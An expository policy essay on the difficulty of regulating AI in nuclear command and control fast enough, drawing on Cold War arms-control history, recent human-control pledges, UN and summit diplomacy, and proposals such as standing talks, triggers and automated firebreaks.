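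The fastest case involved no treaty. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from ships and overseas bases. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, promised similar cuts eight days later. Neither promise was legally binding or subject to inspection, and carrying them out took years.

### How multiple warheads overtook the SALT talks

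A missile with multiple independently targetable warheads, known as a MIRV, can hit several targets at once. The United States first flight-tested such missiles in August 1968. American and Soviet officials had planned to start the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) that autumn, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed them until November 1969.

In April 1970 the United States proposed a ban on testing and deploying missiles with several independently targeted warheads (MIRVs). The ban required inspections on Soviet soil, which Moscow had always refused. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on producing and deploying MIRVs but not on testing them, which would have allowed it to catch up. Each side rejected the other's offer. The first American MIRVs entered service that June, seven months after the talks began.

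The SALT agreement of May 1972 froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count, but did not limit the number of warheads each missile could carry. The United States went on to put up to three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman III missiles, adding as many as 1,100 warheads without adding launchers. The Soviet Union tested its own missiles with independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) in 1973 and deployed thousands of these warheads over the following years. Henry Kissinger, who had directed the American side of the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences of MIRVs more carefully in 1969 and 1970.

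Faster talks might also have failed, because the United States wanted to keep its lead and the Soviet Union did not want a ban that would preserve it. But the slow talks outlasted the period when a ban would have been easiest to check. Each side could watch the other's flight tests from outside, while satellites could not show how many warheads a finished missile carried. The SALT II treaty of 1979 dealt with this by counting every missile of a type tested with multiple warheads as carrying them.

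AI in nuclear command has no equivalent of a missile flight test, since a government can develop and test the software indoors. AI could also change much more during negotiations than missiles did. The SALT talks took about 30 months. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every 129 days, METR's latest estimate, it would grow about 140-fold in that time. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear weapons evolved over decades, while AI may have changed substantially before negotiators finish.

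### What the human-control pledges cover

Governments recognised the problem of AI in nuclear command by January 2021. That month an official US commission recommended that the main nuclear powers affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and that the United States discuss with Russia and China how AI affects crises. According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, all five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT have since made some commitment to human control, and India and Pakistan have issued similar statements.

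Nineteen months after the commission's report, the United States, Britain and France made the first joint pledge in a paper submitted to the 2022 NPT review conference. Presidents Biden and Xi issued theirs in November 2024. The US policy statement in the defence law for fiscal year 2025 followed a month later, and several governments repeated or reworded their positions in 2026. The texts differ in which parts of a nuclear decision they cover.

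| Pledge | Warning and advice | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Carrying out the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | Yes, for "critical" actions | Implied | Yes, for "critical" actions |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | No | Yes | No |
| US law for fiscal year 2025 | No | Implied | Yes |
| China's white paper, November 2025 | Unclear: "relevant weapons systems" | Implied | Unclear |
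| India, February 2026 | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| US national report, May 2026 | Yes, "in all cases" | Implied | Yes, "in all cases" |
| Russia's national report, 2026 | Unclear: humans play "a decisive role" | Implied | Unclear |

These governments clearly agree only that a person should make the final decision. Suppose software screens signals of possible missile launches and discards those it classifies as false. An officer sees the remaining signals, and a president decides what to do. This arrangement is consistent with the Biden–Xi statement, but whether it meets the American, British and French pledge is debatable, because no person sees the discarded signals, and one of them could be the first sign of an attack.

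The American report of May 2026 shows that the Trump administration has kept the human-in-the-loop policy, at least on paper, even without a new Nuclear Posture Review. The report drops the older reference to "critical" actions, which could mean that the policy now covers more or simply that the sentence was shortened. France's report refers to the 2022 pledge.

The term "human in the loop" comes from a 2012 Pentagon definition of weapons that cannot attack a target until an operator has selected and authorised it. A human "on the loop" can stop an attack but doesn't have to approve it. The definition is hard to apply to software that summarises intelligence, which doesn't attack anything. Su and colleagues note that governments have not specified which actions must stay under human oversight, and that some may mean "on the loop" when they promise human control.

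None of the pledges protects against automation bias, so an officer who approves a machine's assessment within seconds would still count as a human in the loop. This vagueness matters most for warning and advice, where AI is already in use. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026), Daryl Kimball quotes the commander of US Strategic Command as saying in March that AI and machine learning were now integral to its mission because they help it analyse large amounts of data.

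Russia objects to putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law doesn't define them. This is true, though the argument also suits Russia, which opposes binding limits. States would usually solve this by negotiating definitions, but in July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the principle into practice or enforce it.

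### Talks between the United States and China

Some contact has taken place since then, but none of it clearly changes this finding. The 2024 statement had no obvious follow-up. The United States and China had held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva that May, but those talks probably did not cover nuclear decisions, and separate talks on nuclear arms had stalled, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024).

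When Xi visited the White House in September 2026, he called for AI to remain under human control and for regular contact between the two militaries. DNA's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* reported that Trump had said before the visit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and the two leaders announced no agreement on AI.

They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The Chinese state news agency gave a vaguer account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

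This understanding covers more than the 2024 statement, which was only about nuclear use, but there is less evidence of what the leaders agreed. In 2024 both governments published matching accounts. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement mentioned the new agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the two governments still have to decide which actions are "major" and how much human involvement is enough, and that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research group, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

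An understanding between leaders can still be useful, because officials rarely start talks on a sensitive subject without one. But the two countries took two years to move from one general statement to another, and the second defines human control no better than the first.

### What happened at the United Nations and the summits

The NPT review conference of April and May 2026 gave states a chance to turn the separate pledges into shared wording. Earlier drafts of the final document mentioned AI in nuclear command. According to InDepthNews, only Russia opposed the mention, which then disappeared from the text.

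The conference failed for a different reason. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), countries could not agree on a paragraph about Iran's failure to meet its obligations. The conference president, Đỗ Hùng Việt, then asked them to agree only on strengthening the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too. Việt called the third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*.

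Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) notes that NPT members last agreed on a final document in 2010. The next conference is in 2031, so at least 21 years will pass between agreed documents. AI did not cause this deadlock, but talks about AI would probably have stalled too, however carefully diplomats had chosen their words.

The UN General Assembly can act much faster because it decides by majority vote. Austria, Mexico and four other countries submitted a draft resolution on AI in nuclear command on 16 October 2025, according to the United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly adopted it 46 days later by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, which is broader than a promise about only the final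 decision. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

The resolution is not legally binding. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, notes that no nuclear-weapon state supported it but still considers it a useful platform for further talks. The three states that made the 2022 pledge voted against a similar principle. The American delegation gave one reason when it opposed a separate resolution on military AI, warning of a global regime that would place a critical technology under "centralized control", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

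American policy on military AI changed within a year. In 2024 only Russia and North Korea voted against the first UN resolution on the subject, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. In 2025 the United States, Israel and Burundi joined them in voting against that year's resolution, while 167 countries voted in favour. The 2025 resolution led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026, which the United States did not attend. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to exchanges of information. Russia firmly rejected anything binding, and participants agreed on little beyond the need for further talks.

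Countries have also held summits outside the UN on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The 2024 summit in South Korea produced a "Blueprint for Action" that repeated the wording of the 2022 pledge almost exactly, and Pakistan endorsed it along with the United States, Britain and France. That made it the most widely supported text to cover warning and advice as well as the final decision. Support shrank at the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, where only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration. The United States and China did not sign.

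Talks on autonomous weapons, which are mostly about conventional war, show how long it can take to agree on a definition. Countries began discussing these weapons under a UN convention in 2014, but it took until September 2026 for nearly 130 of them to agree on a text defining the weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States and Russia had removed several safeguards from the draft, according to a Washington Post report summarised in The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026).

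In November the convention's members gave themselves until 2028 to work out a possible agreement, without promising that it would be binding. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Brazil's ambassador said, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

The most recent statement came on 4 December 2026, when the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, none of which has nuclear weapons, called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026). So far, the forums that need those states' consent have been very slow, while the faster ones have had no power over them.

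### How much time each proposal could save

Most proposals for faster rule-making try to shorten either the wait before governments meet or the time they then need to agree. If meetings are T months apart and a new problem is equally likely to appear at any time, the average delay before a rule exists is

T/2 + n

where n is the number of months needed to reach agreement. With the NPT's five-year cycle and an optimistic six months for agreement, the average is 36 months. At METR's current doubling time, AI task length would grow about 360-fold in that time. With meetings twice a year the average delay is 9 months and the growth about fourfold. Meeting more often than that helps much less, because most of the remaining delay comes from n.

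| Proposal | Time to set up | Response time afterwards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing technical talks | Months, if leaders want them | About 9 months with two meetings a year | Governments can stop attending |
| Triggers for an early review | Months to years | About 7 months, or almost none if a freeze is automatic | Someone has to notice and report the change |
| Rules about functions | Probably years | None while the rule still fits | Disputes about what the rule covers |
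| Automated firebreaks | Years, because of certification | Seconds | They don't stop bad advice to leaders |
| Yearly reports on AI use | Up to a year | 6 months on average before others learn of a change | Others can't check them |

These times are rough estimates, and all of them assume that the governments want the arrangement to work.

The Standing Consultative Commission is a good precedent for standing talks. After SALT, American and Soviet officials met there at least twice a year to discuss suspected treaty violations and unforeseen problems. They kept meeting in the early 1980s, when other arms talks had broken down. Su and colleagues suggest that new talks start with concrete, easily achievable goals. They recommend the REAIM summits and Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament, an American-led discussion forum, as places where nuclear-armed and other states could meet. A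 small group would be better for technical detail, because few governments will describe their warning systems to 85 others.

A trigger is a change that obliges governments to meet early, such as the use of a new type of AI model in missile warning. New START, which has expired, had a weak version of this. Either side could raise a new kind of strategic weapon in the treaty's commission, but the other did not have to agree to anything. If a trigger only requires a meeting within a month, it saves about two months compared with twice-yearly talks. It would save far more if a temporary rule also took effect automatically, such as a ban on connecting the new system to nuclear warning until the review is over. Governments would then have to negotiate that rule only once, in advance. But each government would have to report its own trigger, and the one with the most to gain from a new system would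 have the strongest reason not to report it.

Rules about functions describe what a system may do, whatever technology it uses. A rule that no software may send a launch order without the separate actions of two people would apply to a program from 1980 and to an AI model from 2040. Rules about technology become outdated much faster, as thresholds for training compute already have. SALT counted launchers, so it did not limit MIRVs, the multiple warheads that let one launcher hit three targets. But the rules that last longest are often the hardest to verify. A limit on the number of targets a force could hit would have covered MIRVs, but nobody could have checked it from a satellite.

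Governments can also disagree about what a definition based on function covers, even when a treaty makes provision for new technology. The 1972 treaty on missile defence defined a defensive system by its purpose and provided for talks about any system based on new physical principles. In 1985 the Reagan administration reinterpreted the treaty to allow the development and testing of such systems, including lasers in space. The Clinton administration returned to the stricter reading in 1993.

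The Arms Control Association sets out Kimball's proposal that the major nuclear-armed states hold technical talks about building automated firebreaks into advanced command systems. These would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. One version might be a simple electronic gate that blocks any command from an AI system to change the alert level of nuclear forces. It could react faster than any person, and a country could install it without waiting for a treaty. It would have to meet the always/never standard, so it must not block a genuine order. A firebreak can't stop an order based on a misleading briefing, because the person giving the order is authorized to do so.

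Yearly reports would be the easiest to start, because nuclear-weapon states already submit national reports to NPT conferences. A government could add a list of the nuclear functions in which it uses AI, such as warning, planning or maintenance, without describing the software. Rivals would at least learn which functions to ask about, but they might also learn which to attack, so governments would probably keep the lists short.

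Kimball also wants a formal commitment to effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, either through coordinated statements or, ideally, a binding agreement. Leaders could issue coordinated statements at a single summit. A treaty would be harder for a later government to abandon, but in the United States it would normally need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which the comprehensive test ban has never won.

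Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued the Rome Declaration in July 2026, around an assembly on AI and nuclear war at Castel Gandolfo, near Rome. It calls on governments, with help from AI developers and researchers, to act now to avoid reckless use of AI in nuclear operations. The declaration binds no government, so it has no response time of its own, but appeals like this can help put a subject on the agenda. Scientists including Albert Einstein warned of nuclear war in a 1955 manifesto, which led to regular meetings between Western and Soviet scientists from 1957. Those meetings contributed ideas to the partial test ban of 1963. McNamara sees a similar role for AI experts, but cautions that they are closer to commercial interests than the nuclear scientists were.

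### Can promises about software be worth anything?

The main objection to all of these rules is that nobody can verify compliance. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, explain that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that both sides' experts can check. Under a 1987 treaty, for example, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. AI has no comparable measurement. Researchers are learning to interpret what happens inside a model, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept. Even a perfect inspection would be valid only until someone replaced the software, which could happen an hour after the inspectors left.

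Fujimoto and Benz therefore think the time may not be right for formal limits on military AI, and recommend confidence-building measures in the meantime. An unverifiable promise about software has a nuclear precedent. In January 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to stop aiming their strategic missiles at each other, and did so by the end of May. Neither side could check the other's targeting computers, and either could have restored the old targets within minutes. The agreement did little to reduce the danger of a deliberate attack, but it made an accidental launch somewhat less dangerous, and neither country had to give up anything important to keep it.

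The record is much worse when cheating is valuable. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge biological weapons programme after signing it. A promise not to let AI launch nuclear weapons is closer to the targeting agreement, because few leaders want to hand over that decision anyway. A promise to limit AI in warning and intelligence would be harder to believe, since the military advantage could be large and the software would be easy to hide. Governments' most credible pledges are therefore probably the ones that change their behaviour least.

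Even so, a pledge can have effects at home whether or not a rival trusts it. Officers who object to a new system can cite it, and lawmakers can turn it into law, as Congress did with part of the American position. McNamara describes a more ambitious approach from the Cold War called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction (GRIT), in which one country takes a modest step without waiting for an agreement and keeps encouraging others to match it. Bush's 1991 announcement worked roughly this way. An American president could do the same by publishing a list of the nuclear functions from which AI is excluded and inviting China and Russia to respond. A rival that didn't believe the list could ignore it without losing anything.

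Notifications can help most when the other side can already see part of what is happening. Suppose an AI system generates a false warning and a country briefly raises the alert level of its bombers. Its rival may see the bombers moving on satellite images but not know why. The country could use the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres to explain that there had been a technical fault and say when the bombers would return to normal. The rival couldn't inspect the software, but it could watch whether the bombers stood down on time.
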